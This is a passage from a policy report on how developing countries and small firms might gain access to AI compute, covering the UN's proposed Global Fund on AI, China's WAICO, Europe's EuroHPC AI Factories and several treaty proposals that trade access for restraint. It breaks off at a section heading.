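At the Geneva meeting, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked governments to establish the "proposed Global Fund on AI". Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also called for mandatory technology transfer and for developing countries to control how companies use their national data.

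Similar demands came up when heads of government met at the UN General Assembly in September. AI featured in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects some of the positions. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo backed a capacity-building fund and connected AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. India emphasised each nation's right to develop its own models. Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier development but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

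These governments make different requests and do not act as a bloc. Congo can bargain with minerals that chip and battery makers need. India has a large market and its own AI companies. Many of the fund's likely recipients have no such advantages, so they have the most to gain from a UN scheme but the least power to bring one about.

The United States opposed the UN process throughout. It was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, but only at working level. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

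Washington's opposition to global control of AI makes an American contribution to the fund unlikely, although the government could still give money and American companies could donate without it. Those companies own most of the world's AI compute. By December 2026, UN members had created a scientific panel and the Dialogue, and some had agreed to form a network of centres for building AI skills and capacity in the developing world. No pledge to the fund had been widely reported.

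### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records these signatures, which brought the total to 37.

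The agreement's full text does not appear to be public. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, six of which signed the agreement, gives a fuller summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It lists increasing access to AI technologies and services as one of the aims. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI. Neither account mentions chips, computing time or a duty to supply anything. The treaty could contain such a commitment, but China would have had good reason to announce it.

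President Xi Jinping made more specific offers in Shanghai, pledging 5,000 training places, AI application centres and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If all the training places went to the 37 signatories, each country would get about 135, which could make a real difference to a small weather service or health ministry. Outsiders can also check whether China has provided the places, which they can't do with the UN's "minimum irreducible capacity".

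The pledges also suit China's circumstances. China has little compute to spare while American export controls limit what it can buy, and any machine time it gave to Laos would be unavailable to Chinese companies. Training courses and a shared warning system use far less compute.

At a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, experts described WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. They also said that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. The claim about African countries is doubtful, since *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) lists ten African states among the founders, and three of the eight later signatories are also African.

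Countries seem able to join WAICO and still cooperate with the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. According to the same discussion, many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models. A country that belongs to both groups has another group to ask for help if one supplier cuts it off, though neither has publicly promised to replace the lost access.

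### The four questions applied

| Question | Proposed Global Fund for AI | WAICO and Xi's pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Who is entitled? | No one; the poorest countries could apply for grants | No one, as far as the public summaries show; China offers places and projects |
| To how much? | $1–3 billion in total, with no amount per country | 5,000 training places and a warning system for 30 countries; no stated compute |
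| Who must supply it? | No one; donors choose whether to give | China has made a political promise |
| What happens if supply fails? | The fund finances fewer projects | No published remedy |

Neither programme guarantees access. China's pledges come closer on two of the questions, because they specify a supplier and some quantities. But a pledge from one government can change with its foreign policy, and a recipient that angered Beijing might be afraid to complain about a cancelled course. The UN fund would spread that risk among many donors and include representatives of recipient countries on its steering committee, but it currently has no money.

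The fund could become more like a guarantee without a new treaty on AI. Donors could make binding pledges through bonds, and the fund could publish a minimum number of GPU-hours for each eligible country and keep some hours in reserve as a fallback. Donors would probably resist the published minimum most, because GPU prices have risen by about 30% this year and they could not predict how much the promised hours would cost.

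### Voluntary aid and the case for adoption first

The best argument for voluntary aid is that it can start soon. A treaty obliging the United States to supply compute would need American consent, which the Trump administration has made clear it won't give. A fund needs only a few willing donors. It can also serve places that companies ignore. Guterres points out that even if a $60 billion fund announced at an African summit in 2025 covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing. Aid can also change with needs, while a fixed entitlement to chips would lose most of its relative value within a couple of years.

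Others question whether compute is the right thing to give, since they think poor countries have more to gain from using existing AI than from acquiring the means to develop it. A clinic without reliable electricity does not benefit from a GPU in the capital, and 2.2 billion people are still offline. Business groups made a version of this argument in Geneva. AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls inclusive adoption essential and adds that access to technology is not enough without infrastructure, skills and data. These groups represent companies that want to sell AI services, but the South Centre, which has no such interest, also told the Dialogue that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

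The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF estimates that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, or roughly 0.4% a year. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, gives both figures. They differ too much for both to be a good guide to what a typical poor country should expect. But both institutions say the gains depend on local conditions, which a fund that spent all its money on GPUs would not improve.

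This is a good reason not to build data centres in tier 0 countries, and Guterres mostly does not propose building them. His minimum already includes skills, data and planning. The argument is a weaker reason to provide no compute at all, because someone still has to pay for inference, and a country may need computing time to adapt a model to a language that commercial developers have neglected.

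Adopting AI does not necessarily give a country control over it. Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council in September that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". A country could adopt AI throughout its hospitals and tax offices and become much richer, yet have no recourse if its supplier raised prices or left. For the poorest states that risk may be worth taking, since they lose more by waiting. But the risk grows as they come to rely on the service, so a fund that began with training and cheap access would eventually have to help them secure a second supplier or the means to run a model themselves.

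## Machine time for small firms on Europe's shared supercomputers

Countries that worry about depending on one supplier could buy machines together and share them. Europe has run such a pool since 2021. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers jointly with national governments and gives away part of the computing time. The UN's $3 billion fund is still a target, but EuroHPC has working machines and published rules. Start-ups and small firms can apply to it directly.

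### Who pays and who gets the time

EuroHPC JU has 37 participating states, according to its *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). They govern the organisation together with the European Commission and three industry associations. A 2021 EU regulation provided up to €3.08 billion from the EU budget, on condition that the participating states contributed at least as much.

The regulation divides the cost of each machine between the Union and the country or countries that host it. For high-end machines, the Union pays up to half of the purchase and running costs, and EuroHPC owns the hardware. For mid-range machines, the Union pays up to 35%, and EuroHPC shares ownership with the host. The Council of the EU puts the price of a mid-range machine at €30–50 million and a high-end one at €150–500 million.

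Computing time is divided in proportion to funding. If the Union pays for half of a machine, it gets half of the hours, and the host distributes the rest as it likes. Under the hosting agreement, disputes go to the EU's Court of Justice. A host state therefore pays for something close to a guarantee, with a fixed share of the hours, a named supplier and a court to hear disputes. A small firm can only apply for some of the Union's hours, or for some of its own country's hours if its government offers them.

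### AI Factories

EuroHPC's first machines mostly served scientists, who used them for work such as weather forecasting and drug design. In 2024 the European Union amended EuroHPC's regulation so that it could buy machines designed for AI and give AI start-ups separate access. EuroHPC could also name existing supercomputing centres as "AI Factories" if their machines were powerful enough to train large models. An AI Factory consists of a supercomputer and staff who help users with data, software and training.

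By 2026 EuroHPC had selected 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", which give firms in their country advice and remote access to a supercomputer elsewhere. The plan includes 15 new machines and one major upgrade, which should increase Europe's public AI computing capacity fivefold. In January, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) listed most of the new systems as in procurement or preparation, and several sites were offering older machines in the meantime. France's Alice Recoque, one of the largest, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

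### Three routes for small firms

| Route | Intended for | GPU-hours | Length | How EuroHPC decides | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Beginners | Small amounts that vary by machine | 1–3 months | First come, first served, after a basic check | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Firms with some experience | Up to 50,000 | 1–3 months | First come, first served | 4 working days |
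| Large Scale | Large AI projects | More than 50,000 | Up to 12 months | Expert panel, twice a month | About 10 working days |

All three routes are free for small and medium-sized firms, which EU rules generally define as having fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. At the illustrative $3 an hour used earlier, the largest Fast Lane grant is worth $150,000. It would run about 23 chips for three months. The grant is worth less on EuroHPC's older systems with Nvidia A100 chips, which are roughly a third as fast as H100s.

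Firms compete for a limited share of the Union's computing time. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets aside up to 30% of that time for industrial innovation and up to 25% for AI in science. On a machine where the Union holds half the hours, industrial innovation can use at most 15% of the total. For JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, that is about 31 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 630 full Fast Lane grants.

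The free hours are for innovation, which covers developing and testing a product. Under the 2021 regulation, companies pay market prices for commercial use, which may take up no more than 20% of the Union's time on each machine. LUMI, the Finnish site, offers other industrial users a pay-per-use service.

### One firm's application

Suppose a company in Vilnius with 12 employees wants to adapt an open-weight model to draft and check contracts in Lithuanian. It qualifies because it is small and based in an EU country. It starts with the Playground route, described in EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The company chooses one machine and submits a short application explaining why its project fits the call. Staff check that the company is eligible and the project is technically feasible, but they don't rank the application against others. The company could be using the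 machine within the week.

After a month of tests, the company knows it needs about 40,000 GPU-hours. It applies for the Fast Lane, where, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, applications are approved within four working days and the chosen site provides expert support. The grant gives it the equivalent of 18 chips running continuously for three months. If it then wanted 300,000 hours to train a larger model, it would have to use the Large Scale route and convince a panel of experts.

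The scoring for an earlier AI call suggests how demanding such a panel might be. Reviewers gave each proposal up to five points on each of three criteria (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least three points on every criterion and ten in total, so one that scored three on each would fail. Even successful proposals received time in order of application until the hours for that round ran out. Large Scale applicants who have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for start-ups, skip the evaluation and get priority.

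When the grant ends, the company submits a report, and it must acknowledge EuroHPC in any related publications. If law firms are now willing to pay for the model, the company needs compute to run it every day, but it has no entitlement to that compute. Serving paying customers would most likely count as commercial use, so the company would have to pay EuroHPC's market rate or rent from a cloud company.

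### What the pool has delivered

EuroHPC's January 2026 update reports 30,324 GPUs in operation and 27,104 on the way. EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and EuroHPC's GPU nodes have about four GPUs each. These totals are the same as in a presentation by EuroHPC JU (2025) from the previous October, so they leave out at least the last few months. They also cover every kind of project, including scientific simulations on nodes without GPUs, and don't show how much time went to small firms.

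The average award was about 62,000 node-hours. The update does not give the number of rejected applications, the time applicants waited or the share of awarded hours they used. The promised decision times are short, but applicants can't judge their chances without these figures.

Evaluations of EuroHPC as a whole have been favourable. A study quoted by the Council of the EU found it "particularly effective" at building supercomputers and giving researchers, industry and public bodies access to them. The EU's Court of Auditors criticised European AI policy in general for vague investment targets and weak coordination, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. The auditors published their report in 2024, before the AI Factories existed, so it doesn't assess how well they work.

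*The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), an independent assessment by the European technology policy think tank Interface, examined the first 13 sites. It found that they suit research and the training of medium-sized models, but are not enough to boost commercial AI across the EU. Universities and research institutes dominate the groups that run the sites. Only three of the 13 offered firms access to investors or a wider network of grants, which a start-up may need as much as chips.

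### A grant compared with a frontier training run

The largest training runs have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the repealed American controls on model weights. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,400 full Fast Lane grants. xAI's Colossus supercomputer, which has 200,000 chips according to Interface, could use up one full grant in 15 minutes.

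JUPITER could in principle complete a run of this size in about four months, but only if every other user stopped work. Even if every current and expected GPU in the whole pool were as fast as an H100, together they would equal about 3% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Too small, or underused?

The pool is too small to support a European competitor to OpenAI, but it has a better record in research and adapting models. Interface points to TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters, which its developers trained on LUMI and JUPITER. Swiss researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia chips. Commercial developers have less reason to build models for smaller languages, so public machines can still be useful there even though they are far behind the frontier.

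That defence is weaker for firms. Interface expects business use to remain limited mostly to tasks such as building prototypes and fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular job). A cloud company can give a growing customer more chips the same afternoon, while EuroHPC's grants have fixed sizes and end dates. Start-ups short of money will accept this inconvenience, but those with investors may prefer to pay for a commercial service.

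If enough of them do, public compute could sit idle while officials call for more of it. The published figures don't show whether this is happening. EuroHPC's nodes could supply about 206 million node-hours a year if they all ran continuously, so the 145 million awarded over nearly four years equal about eight and a half months at today's capacity. But the machines opened at different times, and the hosts separately distribute half or more of the hours. A firm may also receive 50,000 hours and need only 20,000. The regulation requires every host to send EuroHPC an audit report and data on the use of access time each January. Publishing those data for each machine would show whether the pool needs more chips or easier access.

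### The planned gigafactories

The EU plans to address the problem of size with AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, costing €4–5 billion apiece. A regulation adopted in January 2026 allowed EuroHPC to support such sites, and in July EuroHPC invited companies to bid for up to seven of them. It planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

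EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) has moved the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for one part and 4 February 2027 for the other, because national governments needed more time to approve their budgets. Most of the public money will have to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reported that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed.

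Private companies will lead the gigafactories. In guidance written before the call, EuroHPC JU capped a national government's contribution at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and expected that contribution to at least match the Union's. Public money would therefore cover at most about a third of the equipment cost. In return, the Union and the host government would receive a percentage of the computing capacity for five years. Each government would decide who could use its share, so a small firm's access would depend on where it is based.

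Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this support as "guaranteed demand". It assures the builders of a customer, but start-ups are not yet guaranteed a set number of hours of machine time. This may be a reasonable way to attract investors, who would otherwise bear the risk of empty data centres, but governments would still need to reserve part of their capacity for small users.

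Stan points out that the gigafactories would also depend on American chips. Of the 16 countries chosen to host AI Factories, nine, including Poland, Greece and Austria, were in Tier 2 under the American chip quotas of January 2025. A European pool protects small firms from high prices more than it protects Europe from American restrictions on chip exports.

### What countries outside the pool can get

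EuroHPC is open to some countries outside the EU. EuroHPC JU's eligibility list for its older machines has 44 countries and territories, including Ukraine, Armenia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. They qualify through the EU's research programmes, which associated countries usually help fund. Tunisia is the only African country on the list.

Applicants from any other country need an exception, which the governing board can grant in "duly justified cases", taking into account the interests of the Union. A start-up in Nairobi would therefore have to show how giving it machine time would benefit Europe.

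There is a respectable argument for this restriction. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, treats EuroHPC as an example of shared public compute and applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, the economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and forests. On this account, lasting commons have clear membership and rules that link what people take to what they contribute. Supercomputer time given to one user is unavailable to others, so European taxpayers can fairly ask why they should give it away. But EuroHPC already gives free time to firms that contribute nothing beyond their taxes, because governments decided that the wider benefits were worth the cost. They could make the same decision about giving a small share to poorer countries.

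Such a share would make open-weight models more useful. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), recommends a public-interest compute strategy that covers fine-tuning and inference as well as development. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that an open licence alone does not put a system within everyone's reach.

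The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is a more direct attempt to reach poorer countries. Switzerland's foreign ministry and its two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, launched it at Davos in January 2024. Their partners include the Finnish centre that runs LUMI and Data Science Africa, a network of researchers. ICAIN aims to provide computing power, data and expert help to researchers who lack them, for projects with a public benefit.

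Machine time can be shared over any distance, and ICAIN avoids EuroHPC's membership problem by including African partners from the start. But it began with selected pilot projects and did not promise any country a set number of hours. It was also designed for research, so a small African company looking for cheap compute is not an obvious beneficiary.

Even a small fixed share would be useful. Alps can supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year. One percent of that is 940,000, nearly twice what the health ministry in the earlier example needs for its X-rays. Switzerland could promise that amount to a group of poorer countries without waiting for a treaty, but it would have to keep the promise even when its own researchers were queuing for the machine.

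## Treaty proposals that offer access in return for restraint

The UN's proposed fund and Europe's shared supercomputers require little of the people they help. Treaties that ban frontier AI development, or confine it to a few licensed projects, would require much more of other countries, which would give up frontier development in return for some access to AI. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Many developing countries think they got less than it promised.

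The leading states would need this bargain too, because restraint by one or two countries would not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A country that could host that developer can therefore offer restraint in exchange for access.

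### An excluded state's choice

Suppose a middle-sized country with good universities is deciding whether to sign such a treaty. (All the figures here are invented.) The treaty promises it access worth $10 billion over ten years. If it stays out, it can spend $6 billion on its own frontier programme, which has a 30% chance of producing benefits worth $40 billion. The programme is therefore worth 0.3 × $40 billion − $6 billion, or $6 billion. If *p* is the chance that the promised access arrives, the country gains by signing only if

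*p* × $10 billion > $6 billion,

which means that *p* must be above 60%. If delivery is no more likely than a coin toss, the promise is worth $5 billion and the country should refuse. The leading states could promise more, but a larger promise costs more to keep. If they doubled the offer to $20 billion and the chance of delivery fell to 25%, the offer would still be worth only $5 billion.

Other circumstances change how much trust the country needs:

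| Situation | Value of staying out | Chance of delivery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $6 billion | 60% |
| If the promise fails, the country can restart its programme late and still gain $2 billion | $6 billion | 50% |
| Sanctions cost countries that stay out $4 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| The country has no realistic programme of its own | $0 | Anything above zero |

Sanctions would let the leading states get other countries to sign by making promises they will probably break. A country such as Togo, which has little to give up, would gain from signing even if there were only a 1% chance that the promises would be kept.

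Delivering the access early would reassure the country but give it a reason to leave the treaty. If it received half on signing, it would already have access worth $5 billion. Staying would bring at most another $5 billion, while its own programme would bring $6 billion, so it would do best to keep the first half and leave. The leading states can prevent this by offering something they can switch off, such as an API account, but a country that relies on one is also the easiest to cheat.

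The calculation leaves out safety. A government that expects an AI race to end in catastrophe gains from a treaty even if it receives no access. But it gets most of the safety benefit whether or not it signs, as long as the larger powers do, so it may still hold out for something in return.

### Chips in return for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an alliance led by the United States and other democracies but open to most states that accept its rules. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and use export controls to keep high-risk AI from non-members. The rules would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, so a small member would give up little beyond the chance to use lax regulation to attract AI companies.

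The states that profit most from frontier AI would have a duty to contribute. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, help with adapting them, reserved inference capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in drafting these commitments. The reserved inference capacity comes closest to a guarantee, but the proposal gives no amount, and its penalties mostly protect the leading states. If a member broke the safety rules, the alliance could expel it and cut off its chips and software. A rich member that stopped contributing would face no specific penalty, and O'Keefe admits that arms control bodies have often been short of money.

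Either side could cheat. A recipient might leave the treaty and keep the chips or model weights it had already received, a danger O'Keefe recognises. A leading state might enforce the rules loosely against its own companies or exempt its military projects, since each member would police itself.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes making access to advanced chips the reward for meeting safety standards. An International AI Agency would set the standards, inspect compliance and promote access. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could buy them again after fixing its regulation. The scheme needs only a few active participants, because the United States,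 Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making these chips.

A compliant country would get permission to buy chips but, as under the American quotas, would still have to find a seller and the money. Setting up a regulator to earn that permission wouldn't be worthwhile for a government that can't afford the chips, unless the agency had a budget for its work on access.

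A buyer could cheat by smuggling chips, or by becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", where foreign companies train models without oversight. The supplier states could punish either by cutting off new chips, since a stockpile soon falls behind the frontier. Belfield also describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital certificate. These would discourage smuggling, but whoever issued the certificates could also disable chips that an honest buyer had paid for. A simpler way for the supplier states to abuse the scheme would be to certify their allies faster.

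### A share in one joint project

A different group of proposals would create one dominant project and let other countries own part of it. The precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how members invested capital and paid for the service they used. Under the interim agreements of 1964, their votes depended on their use of the system, estimated at first from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote, but important decisions usually needed another 12.5%, so it needed the support of some European members.

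The United States kept developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country, and the agreements capped the votes of all new members combined at 17%. Even so, Intelsat served developing countries well. American officials rejected an alternative that AT&T was developing because it needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have connected rich countries. Intelsat also could not charge different prices in different countries, so when competition lowered prices in rich countries, prices fell in poor ones too. Rich members became less willing to support this arrangement after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

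Tying votes to AI use would give the least power to the countries with the least access. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative draft treaty by MacAskill, ties votes to investment instead. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Eight other founders (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15%, and later investors could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", including those that never invested.

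To be in good standing, a non-member must not attack members and must get permission before training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Most countries could not afford a run of that size anyway, since it takes about 700 million H100-hours, or $2.1 billion at the $3 an hour used earlier. Besides its shares, a non-member would get API access, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

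Half of the free shares would go to countries equally and half according to population. If the project made $100 billion a year and 180 countries qualified, the Solomon Islands would receive about $28 million a year, or $35 per person. India would receive about $930 million, or 64 cents per person. But the draft lists the ability to buy H100 chips or better among the extra benefits of membership. The health ministry in the earlier example, which needed 57 chips to read X-rays, might have to use the project's API instead if its country had not joined.

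Either side could cheat, a non-member by training a large model in secret or the project by declaring an honest country no longer in good standing. That declaration would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Since the founders would hold 67% of the shares, all other countries voting together could not block it, and the draft describes no appeal.

### Shares in a company

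*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on the stock market instead of a new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI, probably in the United States, and investors worldwide could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax away their profits or force foreigners to sell.

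Other states would not have to give up anything. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a share in the profits and some votes would feel less need to race, but he expects countries such as China to continue their own programmes for now. The model also allows for an exchange, in which voting shares are reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On the Gini scale of inequality, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he estimates 0.96 for the government project and 0.90–0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. Both are extremely unequal. A poor country that found $100 million to invest in a company worth $1 trillion would own 0.01% of it.

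Shares also give no right to use the company's products. The host government could ban exports of the company's best models, and a foreign state that held shares would then receive dividends from a system its hospitals could not use. Small AI firms might do worst. In the version with a single company, governments could restrict competitors' access to chips and let the company buy those competitors, with no compensation for firms that closed.

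### A halt that leaves small users alone

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI much better than people at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft treaty would therefore stop frontier development everywhere, including in the United States and China. These two countries would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

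MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives limits for training runs, which convert to machine time as follows:

| Size of training run (operations) | Rule | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed | Up to 7,000 | Up to $21,000 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring | 7,000 to 700,000 | $21,000 to $2.1 million |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | Above 700,000 | Above $2.1 million |

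The draft also bans using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to further train an existing model. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

Home users and most university groups could carry on as before. People could keep using existing AI, and the draft expressly permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. But the rules would affect some fairly small organisations. The health ministry could still use AI to read X-rays, though its 57 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The 12-person company in Vilnius that wanted 40,000 GPU-hours to adapt a model for Lithuanian contracts would use about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations on H100s, so it would need approval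 from American and Chinese inspectors.

Scher and colleagues suggest that countries that join could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but they do not say how much. Countries that refused could face sanctions, and the treaty would allow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. In the calculation above, this is the case where pressure makes up for a doubtful promise. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but the coalition could first make sure that the departing country did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A country that felt cheated might therefore be unable to restart its programme.

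The leading states would give up more under this treaty than under any of the others, since they would stop too. They would still have most of the world's chips and the best existing models. A member might cheat by hiding a cluster or finding ways to train with less compute, so the treaty restricts some research and protects whistleblowers. The United States and China would watch each other closely, but neither would have much reason to protect a third country's access.

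### Access as part of a treaty on extreme risks

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes narrower obligations. Binding rules would cover only loss of human control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models that were trained with more than roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on technical standards and decide everything else for themselves. The proposal is based on banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, which added international requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

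Most countries would give up almost nothing. They would get regional computing centres, publicly funded open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, and help adapting open-weight models to their languages and needs. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules unless this access is "real, funded, and early", because they will otherwise suspect the leading states of trying to stop them from catching up.

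Downloaded models and trained engineers are harder to take back than an API account. But the paper's proposal does not require any particular state to pay, so a leading state could sign the treaty and then underfund the programmes. Stauffacher hopes that development banks will finance them and that governments will negotiate the bargain in the UN's Global Dialogue, which the United States opposes. A developer could also evade the rules by reaching dangerous capabilities with less compute, so the compute threshold would need regular review.

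The plan also conflicts with MIRI's, because Stauffacher wants international funds to pay for models that MIRI's limits would prohibit. Under those limits, the Swiss could not train another 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token.

### Whether sharing can intensify a race

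*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and a leader shares other discoveries in exchange. In some conditions neither side gains by breaking the deal, so it needs no outside enforcement. But when being first brings large rewards, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Intuitively, a laggard close behind may prefer to try to win, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

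*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

Together, these results imply that sharing technology can intensify a race if it helps the laggard catch up. A country that had been holding back might then deploy a risky system, and the leader might hurry to stay ahead. The models are highly simplified, but they suggest that the risk depends on what the leader shares and with whom. Free use of a medical AI model would hardly narrow the gap, while chips and training methods could narrow it a lot. Togo is so far behind that neither would start a race. The danger is more realistic for a country like France or Japan, which would also want chips and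 training methods most in return for giving up its own programme.

### Misuse of shared AI

Wider access could also help people who want to cause harm. In 2024 O'Keefe judged that AI models were not yet very useful for making biological weapons, citing a test by the research organisation RAND in which the models' answers were inconsistent, inaccurate or easy to find online. Models have since improved so much that this result is no longer reassuring.

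The usual reply is to monitor access. MacAskill's project would give non-members API access only to the models it chose to release. Belfield would let licensed bodies in participating countries run a model themselves, while the International AI Agency checked that they did not copy it or train it to do dangerous things. But a supplier that can read a ministry's requests may learn about its patients or its negotiating plans. Belfield discusses methods that would show whether a chip was in use without revealing what it was computing. O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such methods would withstand a determined and well-funded opponent.

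Denying access also carries risks. A country that gets nothing has more reason to start an uninspected programme, or to accept AI from a supplier that checks less on how it is used. Most of what small states want, such as crop advice, translation and help with X-rays, doesn't require a model that could design a pathogen. The danger of misuse is a strong reason not to hand out the weights of the most capable models, but a weak reason to deny a hospital monitored use of a diagnostic system.

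### Whether the leading states would keep their promises

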